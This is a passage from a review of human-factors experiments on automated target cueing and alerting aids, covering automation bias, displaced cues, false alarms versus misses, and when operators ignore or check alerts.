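| Scattered trees | 63% | 51% | 8.6 | 14.5 |

On open ground, every observer found the launcher in every image despite the false boxes, but took about a second longer than without boxes. Among the scattered trees, they took almost six seconds longer and made more errors. False boxes seem to do little harm when the target is easy to see and more when the observer is already unsure.

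The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Each percentage for the false boxes comes from 20 images, and all 180 images in the experiment derived from only 87 originals, so one or two odd scenes could change a percentage substantially. The images with false boxes may also have been harder to begin with. It is also unclear whether the boxes persuaded anyone. Observers' confidence with four false boxes averaged 3.9 on the six-point scale, no higher than the 4.1 they reported without boxes. Their low confidence and long searches suggest that they spent their time dismissing boxes and then struggled to find the launcher themselves. Counting the wrong answers that fell on a false box would show how many of the errors were due to automation bias.

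An operator's readiness to accept a mark also depends on how reliable the aid has been. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 expert analysts of radar images with marks of varying reliability. More reliable marks led the analysts to find more of the real targets but also to report more false ones, while less reliable marks lowered both rates. In signal detection terms, the marks changed the analysts' criterion (how much evidence they wanted before reporting a target) but left their ability to tell targets from clutter about the same. If this holds generally, a more reliable aid makes fewer false marks, but operators are more likely to accept each one.

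### Marks that miss by a few degrees

A mark can land beside the target because of errors in the sensor, the software's position estimate, or how the headset sits on the head. In *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues* (Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues, 2024), Army researchers measured how much such errors impair search. They analysed results from 29 soldiers, who used realistic hand grips to steer a simulated infrared sensor across a row of virtual people. The people stood in a 60-degree arc on flat, empty ground, and only one held a rifle. The soldier had 60 seconds to find that person.

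The cue was a symbol above the target, with a matching symbol on a ring that showed which way to turn the sensor. On some trials the cue was exactly right, on others it was 1, 3 or 5 degrees off, and on the rest there was no cue. The researchers also varied the range and the space between people, from half a metre to 20 metres. Each soldier completed 150 trials.

Even the least accurate cue helped. These are the results at the longest range, averaged over all the spacings:

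| Cue | Targets found within 60 seconds | Time saved compared with no cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | |
| 5 degrees off | 94.5% | 12.9 seconds |
| 3 degrees off | 94.9% | 13.4 seconds |
| 1 degree off | 98.6% | 18.1 seconds |
| Exact | 99.3% | 21.2 seconds |

A cue that is never more than 5 degrees off provides most of its benefit by narrowing the search to a strip 10 degrees wide, a sixth of the full arc. The rest of the benefit depends on how many people stand between the mark and the target. At the longest range, with half a metre between people, about 35 people stood within each degree of the scene, so a mark 5 degrees off had roughly 175 people between it and the armed person. At the closest range, with 20 metres between people, there would usually have been one at most. This is why exact and displaced cues both saved about four seconds at close range.

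The sensor's zoom probably mattered too. At the longest range, soldiers had to zoom in to make out the rifle, and the zoomed picture covered only 2.7 degrees. A soldier who centred it on a mark 1 degree off would still have had the target near the edge, but a mark 3 degrees off would have left the target outside the picture. The soldier would then have had to sweep sideways without knowing which way to go. Averaged over all ranges, soldiers were not significantly slower with cues 1 degree off than with exact ones, but they were with cues 3 and 5 degrees off. The precision an aid needs may therefore depend on how wide the operator's view is during the final check.

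Cues that were exact or 1 degree off saved more time when people stood close together than when they were widely spaced. With cues 3 or 5 degrees off, the extra saving was too small to distinguish from chance. Without a cue, soldiers at the longest range searched for about 30 seconds in the sparsest scenes and 49 seconds in the densest, where they found the target only 39% of the time. An earlier experiment at the same Army centre, presented in 2019, found a similar pattern for range, in that how far off the cue was mattered more when the target was farther away.

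The soldiers rarely mistook the person nearest the mark for the target. Across more than 4,000 trials, they failed 127 times. They ran out of time in 105 of those trials and made a wrong choice in the other 22. Graybeal and colleagues accepted any answer within 1.35 degrees of the target, so a soldier who blindly selected the spot under a mark 1 degree off would have been scored as correct. Those trials therefore can't reveal automation bias. With the larger displacements, the same behaviour would have counted as an error, and soldiers still succeeded on about 98% of trials.

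This result is very different from that of the toy-brick experiments, where most people accepted the wrong object. The soldiers had a clear test, whether a person had a rifle, and didn't need to remember a picture. They had also practised with marks that were 5 degrees off, so they had reason to treat a mark as showing only the general area of the target. And every scene contained an armed person, so a soldier who found nobody suspicious at the mark could be sure the target was somewhere else. The experiment doesn't show what soldiers would do if the aid marked a crowd in which nobody was armed.

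### Marks that suggest the wrong identity

An aid can suggest an identity without displaying a label. If software detects enemy soldiers more readily than friendly ones, perhaps because its training images contained more of them, then a box around a figure is a sign that the figure is hostile. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017) studied this with 28 soldiers, who looked for human figures in an immersive virtual environment and decided whether each was hostile or friendly. They did this by day and by night, with and without a detector. Depending on the condition, the detector favoured hostile figures, friendly figures or neither.

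The detector helped soldiers find figures, especially at night. Soldiers were also better at telling whether a figure was hostile or friendly when the detector had marked it, possibly because finding a figure sooner gave them more time to study it. The detector's bias affected how much evidence soldiers wanted before calling a marked figure hostile.

An invented example shows how far the bias ought to move that criterion. Suppose a soldier faces 100 hostile and 100 friendly figures, and the detector marks 80 of the hostile ones and 40 of the friendly ones. Two-thirds of the marked figures are then hostile, but only a quarter of the unmarked ones are (20 of 80). A soldier who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should need less evidence to call a marked figure hostile than an unmarked one. Signal detection theory expresses this with a ratio called beta. The soldier compares how likely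 a figure's appearance would be if it were hostile with how likely it would be if it were friendly, and answers "hostile" when the first is more than beta times the second. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, then

best beta = number of friendly figures ÷ number of hostile figures

For marked figures this is 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5. For unmarked figures it is 60 ÷ 20, or 3.

The soldiers' criterion for marked figures shifted with the detector's bias, but by less than the ideal rule requires. Psychologists call this pattern "sluggish beta", where "sluggish" refers to the size of the adjustment, not to reaction time. In the example, a soldier who used a beta of 0.7 for marked figures would be sluggish.

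A soldier who adjusts too little calls fewer of the 40 marked friendly figures hostile than a perfectly calculating one would, but also misses more of the 80 real enemies. If shooting a friend is much worse than missing an enemy, the best beta is above 0.5, so an adjustment that looks too small by the simple formula may be about right. Reiner and colleagues therefore advise judging a biased detector by the operation it will be used in. They also suggest that telling operators about a known bias may help them identify targets. That seems sensible, because soldiers in the field may seldom learn who a marked figure really was, and so have little chance to work out the bias from experience.

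Other aids name the target. See and colleagues review several experiments from the early 1990s in which people sorted infrared images of ships into seven classes while an aid recommended an answer. In Kibbe and Weisgerber's experiment, the aid was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. People did significantly better with the 70% and 90% aids than alone, but their performance with the 50% aid was not significantly different from their unaided performance. They must have rejected many of its wrong answers, because anyone who accepted every recommendation would have been right only half the time.

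Listing several possible targets can make a false cue more harmful. In the experiment by Entin, Entin and Serfaty, one version of the aid listed the three types of target that best matched each marked object. This version gave the best detection when the aid marked few non-targets and the worst when it marked 40% of them. Seeing three plausible targets listed beside a harmless object may make operators more likely to mistake it for a target, but the review doesn't establish that this was the cause.

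### What the operator could have checked

With the toy bricks, the marked object was in full view, but people could no longer see the picture that would have shown it was a lookalike. Those using the arrow could make up for this only by searching the room for a better match, which took a long time. In the 2023 experiment, those who rejected a wrong arrow took 41 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 11. The figures were 38 and 15 seconds with the map, and 52 and 38 with the icon. People who rejected the cue may have noticed the lookalike sooner, because they then had to satisfy themselves that the real target was absent. But an operator under fire rarely has an extra half minute. Keeping the picture on the display beside the arrow would let operators compare it directly with the marked object in much less time, so it would be worth testing.

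The soldiers looking for a rifle had better evidence and, in most cases, enough time. Anyone who zoomed in on the right person could see the rifle, so the main effect of a misplaced mark was a delay of some seconds. If the time limit had been 20 seconds instead of 60, many of those delays would have led to missed targets. Some systems can relax the time limit by storing images, as De Maio and Becker's simulated helicopter did for aviators who had returned to cover.

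Extra time helps only if the image contains more detail to find. Observers of the radar images could look for as long as they liked, yet they missed the launcher in about half of the cluttered scenes where every box was false. The launcher was only about ten pixels long and differed mainly in length from a similar truck, which was about seven pixels long. In the ship experiment, Kibbe and Weisgerber gave people two, four, six or eight seconds to decide, and the extra time made no difference to accuracy. When the image lacks the necessary detail, an operator needs a sharper image or a second sensor to find out that the aid is wrong.

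## Are false alarms worse than misses?

Designers cannot remove all of an aid's errors, but they can choose which kind it makes more often by moving the alerting threshold. They usually set the threshold low because they assume that a missed target does far more harm than a needless alert. That assumption does not account for how operators react to the errors, and their reactions may do more harm than the errors themselves.

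### Meyer's hypothesis

Joachim Meyer, who separated compliance from reliance, proposed that false alarms should lower only compliance and misses should lower only reliance. The reason, according to Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, is that only the PPV should matter to the operator when the aid alerts, and only the NPV when it is silent. Meyer's analysis describes how a rational operator would respond, and experimenters have tested whether real operators do.

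The hypothesis makes clear predictions when the operator has a second task. Suppose an operator has to keep a drone on course while an automated aid checks the video for targets. If the aid misses many targets but never raises a false alarm, the operator has to keep looking at the video even when the aid is silent. That takes time away from flying, so the drone will wander off course more. But the operator will respond to alerts at once, because every alert is true.

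If the aid raises many false alarms but never misses a target, the operator can safely ignore the video until an alert sounds. Between alerts, the operator should fly as well as with a perfect aid. False alarms should hurt performance after an alert, when the operator is slow to look or double-checks before acting.

False alarms also interrupt the operator. Checking 20 false alerts takes time away from flying even if the operator fully trusts the aid when it is silent, so poor flying with an aid prone to false alarms doesn't contradict Meyer. A fair test has to measure performance on the second task while the aid is silent.

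### Tests in a drone simulator

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, ran two experiments using the simulated flights described earlier. An aid monitored gauges for system failures while participants also steered the drone through waypoints and searched the ground for targets. The aid didn't mark targets, but as with target cueing, operators had to choose between trusting it and checking. With the less reliable aids, false alarms were associated with poorer detection of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were relatively independent, much as Meyer had proposed.

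In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) added eye tracking. They divided 39 student pilots into four groups and gave each group a different aid or none. Ten systems failed during the experiment. The false-alarm-prone aid raised three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone aid missed three failures and raised one false alarm.

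| | Unaided | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the gauges, quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Gaze on the search image, quiet periods | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Time from alert to first look at the gauges, busy periods | | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected, busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Most of these results fit the hypothesis. Pilots with the miss-prone aid watched the gauges more than pilots with no aid, and had less time for the search image. They also found fewer ground targets, although the difference was only marginally significant. When an alert sounded, they looked at the gauges as quickly as pilots with a perfect aid. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took four times as long to look if they were busy inspecting a target. They then spent about seven more seconds checking the gauges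 before responding. They detected fewer than half of the failures that occurred while they were busy, though the aid alerted them to nearly all failures.

The time pilots spent watching the gauges in quiet periods fits less well. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid watched them about twice as long as pilots with a perfect aid, and not significantly less than pilots with no aid. Wickens and colleagues suspected that false alarms had made pilots distrust the aid in general. But the aid also missed one failure in ten, so some watching was justified.

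### An aid that never misses

These experiments gave each participant only a few errors of each kind, and their measures of the second task were not very sensitive. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley designed a stronger test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), which became a journal article in 2007. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while monitoring a gauge lower on the screen. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Participants had to add the thousands shown by a bar to the hundreds shown by a needle, then work out whether the total was within a permitted range, which changed on every 30-second trial.

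Each student completed 80 trials after practice, and the system failed on half of them. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but also alerted on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The miss-prone aid caught only 8 of the 40 failures and never alerted falsely. Both imperfect aids were right on 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%. The false-alarm-prone aid had a PPV of 56% and an NPV of 100%, and these values were reversed for the miss-prone aid.

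Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error only until a failure or false alarm occurred, so no alert had yet interrupted the participant.

| | Unaided | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error before any alert | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Participants' sensitivity to failures (d') | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time after a true alert | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

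(The unaided response time comes from the same trials without the alert. In their text, Dixon and colleagues give the tracking figures for the unaided and perfect-aid groups the other way round, but they describe the perfect-aid group as the better one, so they appear to have swapped the numbers.)

The miss-prone aid reduced reliance but not compliance, as Meyer predicted. Participants tracked less well because they had to watch the gauge, but they responded to true alerts as fast as people with a perfect aid did.

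The false-alarm-prone aid reduced compliance, as predicted. It slowed responses to true alerts and lowered participants' sensitivity below that of people with no aid. But participants also tracked badly before any alert sounded, even though the aid never missed a failure. They still tracked worse than the perfect-aid group when the analysis included only trials with no failure and no alert. Dixon and colleagues concluded from this that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance, while misses damage only reliance. They judged false alarms to be worse overall, although the difference in tracking between the two imperfect aids could have been due to chance.

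The evidence for reduced reliance is less clear than this conclusion suggests. When the false-alarm-prone aid was correctly silent, participants agreed that nothing was wrong 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the perfect aid and 82% for the miss-prone one. So false alarms lowered reliance as measured by where people put their effort, but not by their answers. However, the 92% comes from only eight silent trials per person.

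Participants may also have had a good reason to look at the gauge early. The false-alarm-prone aid alerted on 72 of the 80 trials, always within the first 12 seconds. Someone who expects to check a hard-to-read gauge within seconds might sensibly read it in advance, even if they completely trust the aid when it is silent. Dixon and colleagues doubted this explanation because reading ahead should have made responses faster, and they were slower. But responses could still have been slow if people read ahead and then checked again after the alert. If this explanation is right, the effect on tracking should shrink when alerts are rare.

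### Why false alarms might reduce trust in silence

Dixon and colleagues also suggested that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A false alarm makes a sound and sends the operator to look for a target that isn't there, whereas a miss may go unnoticed. People who keep noticing errors may decide that the aid is bad without considering which kind of error it makes. According to Wiczorek and colleagues, Rice and McCarley (2011) found the same asymmetry in a target detection task and offered the same explanation.

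Wiczorek and colleagues tested this by making false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Their 60 students had two seconds to decide whether a blurred grid of nine digits contained a 3 (the threat). Before each image, the aid always showed either a red cue for a threat or a green cue for no threat. After every answer, participants learned whether they were right. The researchers measured compliance as how much more readily people answered "threat" after a red cue than with no cue, and reliance as how much less readily they did so after a green cue.

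In two groups, the red cues were right 90% of the time, and the green cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Compliance with the red cues was about the same in both. In the other two groups, the green cues were right 90% of the time, and the red cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Reliance on the green cues differed between these two groups. When a quarter of the red cues were false, participants ignored the green ones, answering "threat" about as readily as they did with no cue. False alarms had again reduced trust in the aid's "all clear", even though misses were just as easy to notice. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a threat than of raising a false alarm. If so, any doubt about the aid would first make them less willing to accept its "all clear".

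The loss of reliance did not make false alarms more harmful than misses in this experiment. Participants detected threats about equally well whether the aid's red cues were 75% correct and its green cues 90% correct, or the reverse. This result applies to conditions in which participants had no second task, half of the images contained a threat, and both kinds of wrong answer lost the same number of points.

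Other experiments support Meyer's original version. Chancey and colleagues (2017) gave 88 people a simulated flight task and an alerting system that was 60% or 90% reliable. False alarms affected only compliance, and misses affected only reliance. In Schuler's dual-task experiments, people used the feedback after each trial to adjust separately to the PPV and the NPV. In his meta-analysis, compliance rose with PPV and reliance rose with NPV. This confirms the expected effect of each error but doesn't show whether false alarms also reduce reliance.

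Researchers agree that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, but they dispute whether false alarms also reduce reliance. Experiments with similar designs have produced different results on this question.

### An experiment that favoured false alarms

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe reached nearly the opposite practical conclusion from Dixon and colleagues. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within about three miles of their own. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. An aid warned of conflicts by sound or by a coloured border around the traffic display.

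In one experiment, the aid made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in every 80 aircraft. In the other, which used 12 new pilots, the aid had a lower threshold and made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. It was 75% reliable in both. If false alarms were the more harmful error, the pilots using the aid with the lower threshold should have done worse.

Pilots whose aid seldom missed a conflict did better at both detecting conflicts and tracking than pilots whose aid made as many misses as false alarms. Their sensitivity to conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89, and their average tracking error was 245, compared with 274. They responded to conflicts more slowly in some conditions, such as when the tracking was easy, but not overall. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a moderately low alert threshold is justified. They attributed the better tracking to reliance on the aid, which let pilots spend less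 time watching the traffic.

The eye movement data do not support that explanation. Colcombe's doctoral dissertation, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations* (2006), reports the same two experiments and finds no difference between them in how pilots divided their gaze between the two displays. The dissertation's abstract states that higher false alarm rates made tracking worse, but the tracking figures in its results match those in the article.

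The improvement in detecting conflicts is also suspiciously large, given that the aid's sensitivity was only slightly higher in the second experiment, at about 1.5 instead of 1.3. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that some pilots responded later, when it was easier to see whether two aircraft would come too close, but they admit that much of the improvement remains unexplained. They tested each threshold in a separate experiment with a different group of 12 pilots, so some other difference between the groups may have contributed. The results are good evidence that a few extra false alarms need not be harmful, but weaker evidence that they help as much as they appeared to here.

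### Gunners who also control a robot

False alarms and misses may also affect different people differently. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, studied this for the US Army, which was considering having tank gunners also control unmanned ground vehicles. In a simulator, 24 students searched for hostile targets around their own vehicle, looked for other targets through the unmanned vehicle's camera and answered spoken questions. An automated aid showed the direction of a hostile target with a red dot on a diagram of their own vehicle and a vibration from one of eight small devices worn around the waist.

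Each 15-minute drive had ten hostile targets and ten civilians. The students had to report both, but the aid never cued the civilians. Half of the students had an aid that cued all ten hostile targets and raised eight false alarms. The others had one that cued only two of the ten and raised no false alarms. Dixon and colleagues used the same hit and false alarm rates, so each aid was again 60% reliable.

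Averaged over three versions of the robot task, the students found 66% of hostile targets with the false-alarm-prone aid and 55% with the miss-prone one. They did not trust either aid blindly, since they failed to find a third of the targets the false-alarm-prone aid cued, and found most of their targets without a cue when using the miss-prone one. They found about 77% of the robot's targets with either aid. They found fewer civilians with the false-alarm-prone aid (36%) than with the miss-prone one (49%). This would fit attentional tunnelling, since the false-alarm-prone aid gave nine times as many cues. In the pair's earlier experiment with a perfect aid, gunners also found fewer civilians with cues than without them.

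Chen and Terrence found a clearer pattern when they used a questionnaire to divide the students by attentional control, the ability to concentrate and switch between tasks. Students who rated their control as high detected fewer hostile targets with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone aid, while those who rated it as low did the opposite. The same pattern held for targets seen through the robot's camera.

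Chen and Terrence suggest that people with low attentional control have trouble doing several tasks at once, so they follow the aid. This works well if the aid cues every target, even if many of its cues are false, but badly if it misses eight in ten targets. People with high attentional control prefer to rely on their own search, so they find many of the targets the aid misses but also ignore cues that would have helped. If this is right, whether an experiment finds false alarms worse than misses could depend on who took part.

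The finding needs repeating with more people, because dividing 24 students by aid and by attentional control leaves about six in each group. Chen and Terrence also report the same pattern for the civilians as significant, but the test statistic they give falls short of the usual threshold. The questionnaire measures how well people think they control their attention, which may differ from how well they do. The two groups did not differ in how much they said they trusted the aid, though the explanation implies they should have.

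### What determines which error is worse

The size of the error rates explains much of the disagreement between Dixon and colleagues and Wickens and Colcombe. Dixon and colleagues compared extremes, with an aid whose alerts were false almost half the time. Wickens and Colcombe made a much smaller change. Lowering the threshold cut the misses from ten to four but reduced the PPV only from about 78% to 70%, so pilots had much less reason to worry that the aid had missed a target and little more reason to doubt its alerts. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems with a PPV well below 50%, which are common where targets are rare.

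A few misses may also matter more than a few false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which Gérard and Manzey found that even a small number of misses sharply reduced reliance, whereas positive predictive value (PPV) had to fall further before people complied less. The worse error could therefore depend on the quality of the aids being compared, with misses worse for fairly good aids and false alarms worse for poor ones.

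How hard an alert is to check also matters. In the drone experiments of 2006, the gauges had green and red zones, so operators could tell a false alarm from a true one at a glance, and false alarms and misses had largely separate effects. When Dixon and colleagues used a gauge that required mental arithmetic, false alarms harmed both tasks. Finding a camouflaged vehicle in a video is more like doing the arithmetic than reading the coloured zones. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) tested an aid that looked for military targets that were very hard to find in a drone simulator. Directing people's attention to a false-alarm-prone aid made overall performance worse. In a review of that work, Dixon and colleagues report that false alarms disrupted the second task at least as much as misses did.

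Misses and false alarms can both hurt the operator's performance on the second task. If the aid tends to miss targets, the operator looks away from that task to search for them whenever the aid is silent. Each false alarm also interrupts the task. A task that needs constant attention, such as flying by hand, will suffer from both errors. One that the operator can pause without loss may suffer from neither, and then the choice between more misses and more false alarms depends mainly on how many targets the operator finds.

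Finally, the errors differ in their consequences and in number. The laboratory comparisons could make the two aids equally reliable only because half of the trials contained a target or a failure. Suppose the two aids in Dixon and colleagues' study each searched 1,000 locations, ten of which held targets. The false-alarm-prone aid would find all ten targets but raise 792 false alarms, making it 21% reliable. The miss-prone aid would find two targets and raise no false alarms, making it 99% reliable. The experiments show how operators respond to equal numbers of false alarms and misses. Where targets are rare, a designer who lowers the threshold must accept many false alarms for each miss avoided.

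In the earlier example of an aid with a d' of 2.56, the number of false alarms per extra target rises quickly as the threshold drops. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one finds about three more of the ten targets and adds 89 false alarms, or about 29 for each extra target. If each false alarm takes five seconds to dismiss, the operator spends nearly two and a half minutes per extra target. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds about one more target and adds 303 false alarms, which raises the time to about 28 minutes per extra target. An analyst working through stored images might accept the shorter time, but a helicopter crew exposed to fire could not. Both figures assume that the operator keeps checking every alert with the same care, however many turn out to be false.

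## When do operators start to ignore alerts?

After repeated false alarms, operators tend to respond to alerts more slowly or ignore more of them, including true ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz examines how the effect depends on the probability of the threat and on time pressure, and whether explaining the cause of a false alarm restores people's belief in the warnings.

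Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe a 1995 experiment in which Getty and colleagues found that people responded quickly to alerts when the PPV was at least 39% (that is, when at least 39% of alerts were true), but slowly when it was only 25%.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) counted how often people responded to alerts at all. They gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alerts, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alerts roughly as often as the alerts were true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alerts or none.

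If people can't tell true alerts from false ones, probability matching produces more wrong answers than an all-or-none policy. Suppose 75 of 100 alerts are true and an operator picks 75 at random to act on. About 56 of those will be true, and about 6 of the 25 ignored alerts will be false, so the operator is right about 62 times. An operator who acted on every alert would be right 75 times. If only 25 of the alerts are true, an operator who matches is again right about 62 times, and one who ignores them all is right 75 times. This comparison treats acting on a false alert and ignoring a true one as equally bad, but they seldom are when the alert is about a missile launcher.

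### When ignoring an alert is a mistake

Let C_f be the cost of acting on a false alert and C_m the cost of ignoring a true one. An operator who acts on every alert without checking pays C_f whenever the alert is false, so the average cost per alert is (1 − PPV) × C_f. An operator who ignores every alert pays PPV × C_m on average. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − PPV) × C_f < PPV × C_m

Adding PPV × C_f to both sides and rearranging gives the rule:

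act when PPV > C_f ÷ (C_f + C_m)

If a missed target and a needless response are equally bad, the limit is 50%. If a missed target is nine times as bad, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The aid in the 1,000-location example has a PPV of 8.3%, so an operator who could not check its alerts should ignore them all, even though the aid is 90% reliable. If a missed target were 12 times as bad as a needless response, the limit would drop to 7.7% and the same operator should act on every alert. So there is no single PPV below which it becomes reasonable to ignore an aid.

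Operators can check most target cues by looking at the marked place. Schuler sets out a version of the rule for this situation, which he credits to his supervisor, Jessie Yang. Suppose a check costs k and always reveals whether the alert is true. Checking is then better than ignoring the alert if k is less than PPV × C_m, and better than acting on it at once if k is less than (1 − PPV) × C_f. In other words,

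check when k ÷ C_m < PPV < 1 − k ÷ C_f

Suppose a needless response counts as a loss of 1 unit, a missed target as 9 and a check as 0.2. Checking an alert is then better than ignoring it or responding without a check if the PPV is between about 2% and 80%, so the operator should check every alert from the aid with the 8.3% PPV. The range narrows as the loss from a check grows, and in this example it disappears at 0.9 units. Since much of that loss is time taken from other work, a busy operator has more reason to ignore alerts than an idle one.

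### Alerts that people can and cannot check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 256 students worked in the control room of a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system showed a red light for each container it classified as faulty and a green light for the rest. Students had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, and they also had to do arithmetic to order chemicals. A correct decision earned two points, and either kind of error lost two.

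The alarm system always caught 80% of faulty containers and raised false alarms on 40% of good ones. The researchers changed only the base rate of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, which produced PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. After a practice session, they showed each student the exact numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections to expect.

The 56 students in the first experiment could not check the alerts. Responding to a false alert and ignoring a true one counted equally as errors, so the students should have responded to alerts when the PPV was above 50% and ignored them when it was below. In the second half of the experiment, they responded to nearly all alerts at PPVs of 70% and 90%, but to only about 16% at a PPV of 10%.

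At PPVs up to 50%, the average response rates looked like probability matching, but many individuals did not follow that pattern. Of the 35 students at these levels, 16 ignored at least 90% of the alerts and three responded to all of them. The other 16 responded to some alerts, usually more than matching would predict (for example, 66% at a PPV of 50%). A group average can therefore hide people who ignore nearly all alerts.

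Some of the students who ignored nearly every alert had alerts with a PPV of 50%, at which acting on an alert and ignoring it earned the same on average. Ignoring the alerts left more time for ordering chemicals, so it was a good choice under the scoring rules.

In the second experiment, 80 students could check an alert by calling up an image of the container. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. Ignoring alerts almost disappeared. Of the 32 students with PPVs of 10% or 30%, only two ignored more than half of the alerts in the second half of the experiment, and none ignored 90%. Checking was the most common response at every PPV up to 70%. As a result, students made better decisions about alerts that were mostly false (98% correct at a PPV of 10%) than about alerts that were mostly true (82% correct at 70%).

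The students checked alerts more than the scoring rules justified. Judging by how fast they ordered chemicals in the first experiment, they lost roughly one point during an eight-second check, while turning a wrong decision into a right one gained four. Checking was therefore worthwhile only at PPVs between about 25% and 75%, and students whose alerts had a PPV of 10% would have scored higher by ignoring them.

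Students at a PPV of 90% were much more willing to accept the same risk. They responded to most alerts without checking, although one in ten was false. Manzey and colleagues suggest that students may have thought missing a fault in a chemical plant was worse than making a needless repair, regardless of the scoring. They may also have felt that an error made by following the alarm system was more excusable than one made by ignoring it.

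In the third experiment, lengthening each check to about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly, and just three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of the alerts. The fourth experiment went back to the eight-second check and gave another 60 students a third task, changing the plant's coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. Students at a PPV of 10% now ignored most alerts, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Those at 30% still mostly checked, and those at 70% mostly responded without checking. The higher workload brought back the cry-wolf effect, but it also moved the students' behavior closer to the cost rule.

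In these experiments, checking always gave the right answer. When a second look may not settle the matter, as with the cluttered radar images, checking is less worthwhile and operators are more tempted to ignore alerts. Where operators cannot check at all and a miss would be disastrous, Manzey and colleagues advise requiring them to respond to every alert, as airlines do with collision-avoidance warnings in the cockpit. They also mention the option of alerts that show how likely the danger is.

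Schuler gives the figures behind Gérard and Manzey's 2010 finding that people are more sensitive to misses than to false alarms. When the PPV fell from 90% to 70%, participants complied without checking about 25% less often. A smaller fall in the NPV, from 98% to 93%, reduced reliance by the same amount. However, the first change tripled the share of alerts that were false, from 10% to 30%, and the second more than tripled the share of silences that were wrong, from 2% to 7%. People therefore reacted about equally to both changes in proportion to the increase in errors. Schuler and the 2014 article may share participants, since their simulated plant, PPVs and NPVs match.

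### Learning from experience which alerts to ignore

The researchers told the students in the chemical plant the PPV, but field operators usually have to work it out for themselves. Participants in Schuler's experiment with tracking and threat images worked it out from feedback after each of 100 ten-second trials. They could check an alert by leaving the tracking task to look at the images. The table shows how they responded to alerts in the first and last quarters of the experiment.

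| PPV | Ignored without checking, first quarter | Ignored without checking, last quarter | Checked, last quarter | Complied without checking, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 8% | 36% | 59% | 6% |
| 33% | 5% | 28% | 54% | 18% |
| 46% | 0% | 5% | 65% | 29% |
| 57% | 5% | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 67% | 2% | 2% | 44% | 54% |

With the two worst aids, participants ignored few alerts at first but about a third by the end. By the last quarter, six of the 25 people with the worst aid were ignoring more than 90% of its alerts. They did this even though, unlike the students in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, they could check the alerts.

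The difference may come from how many points participants lost by checking. Schuler estimated that each check lost them about four points in the tracking task, while a correct answer about the threat earned at most five. By that estimate, checking would not have been worthwhile at any PPV. Participants should have followed alerts without checking when the PPV was above 50% and ignored them when it was below, and most groups moved in that direction.

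Schuler's estimate of how much checking lowers tracking scores is open to doubt, because he compared trials where participants checked with trials where they didn't, and people who checked often may also have been worse at tracking. But the true loss would have to be below 2.5 points, well under his estimate, for checking to be worthwhile at any PPV.

In a meta-analysis, Schuler pooled 22 dual-task studies published between 1996 and 2021. For every 10-point rise in PPV, people complied with about 7 more alerts in every 100 without checking. For every 10-point rise in NPV, they relied on the aid without checking in about 9 more silences in every 100. The difference between the two slopes (0.74 and 0.89) could easily be due to chance.

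People checked more often as the aids got worse, by about 5 percentage points for every 10-point fall in PPV and about 9 for every 10-point fall in NPV. They were more likely to check an alert than to comply with it blindly when PPV was below about 70%, and more likely to check a silence than to rely on it blindly when NPV was below about 60%. These figures are tentative because only three of the articles reported how often people checked alerts, and only two reported how often they checked silences. The thresholds could be quite different in studies where checking was easier or harder.

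The meta-analysis shows why a drop in compliance is poor evidence of a cry-wolf effect. Operators who stop obeying alerts blindly may be ignoring them or may have started to check them, and true alerts go unanswered only when operators ignore them.

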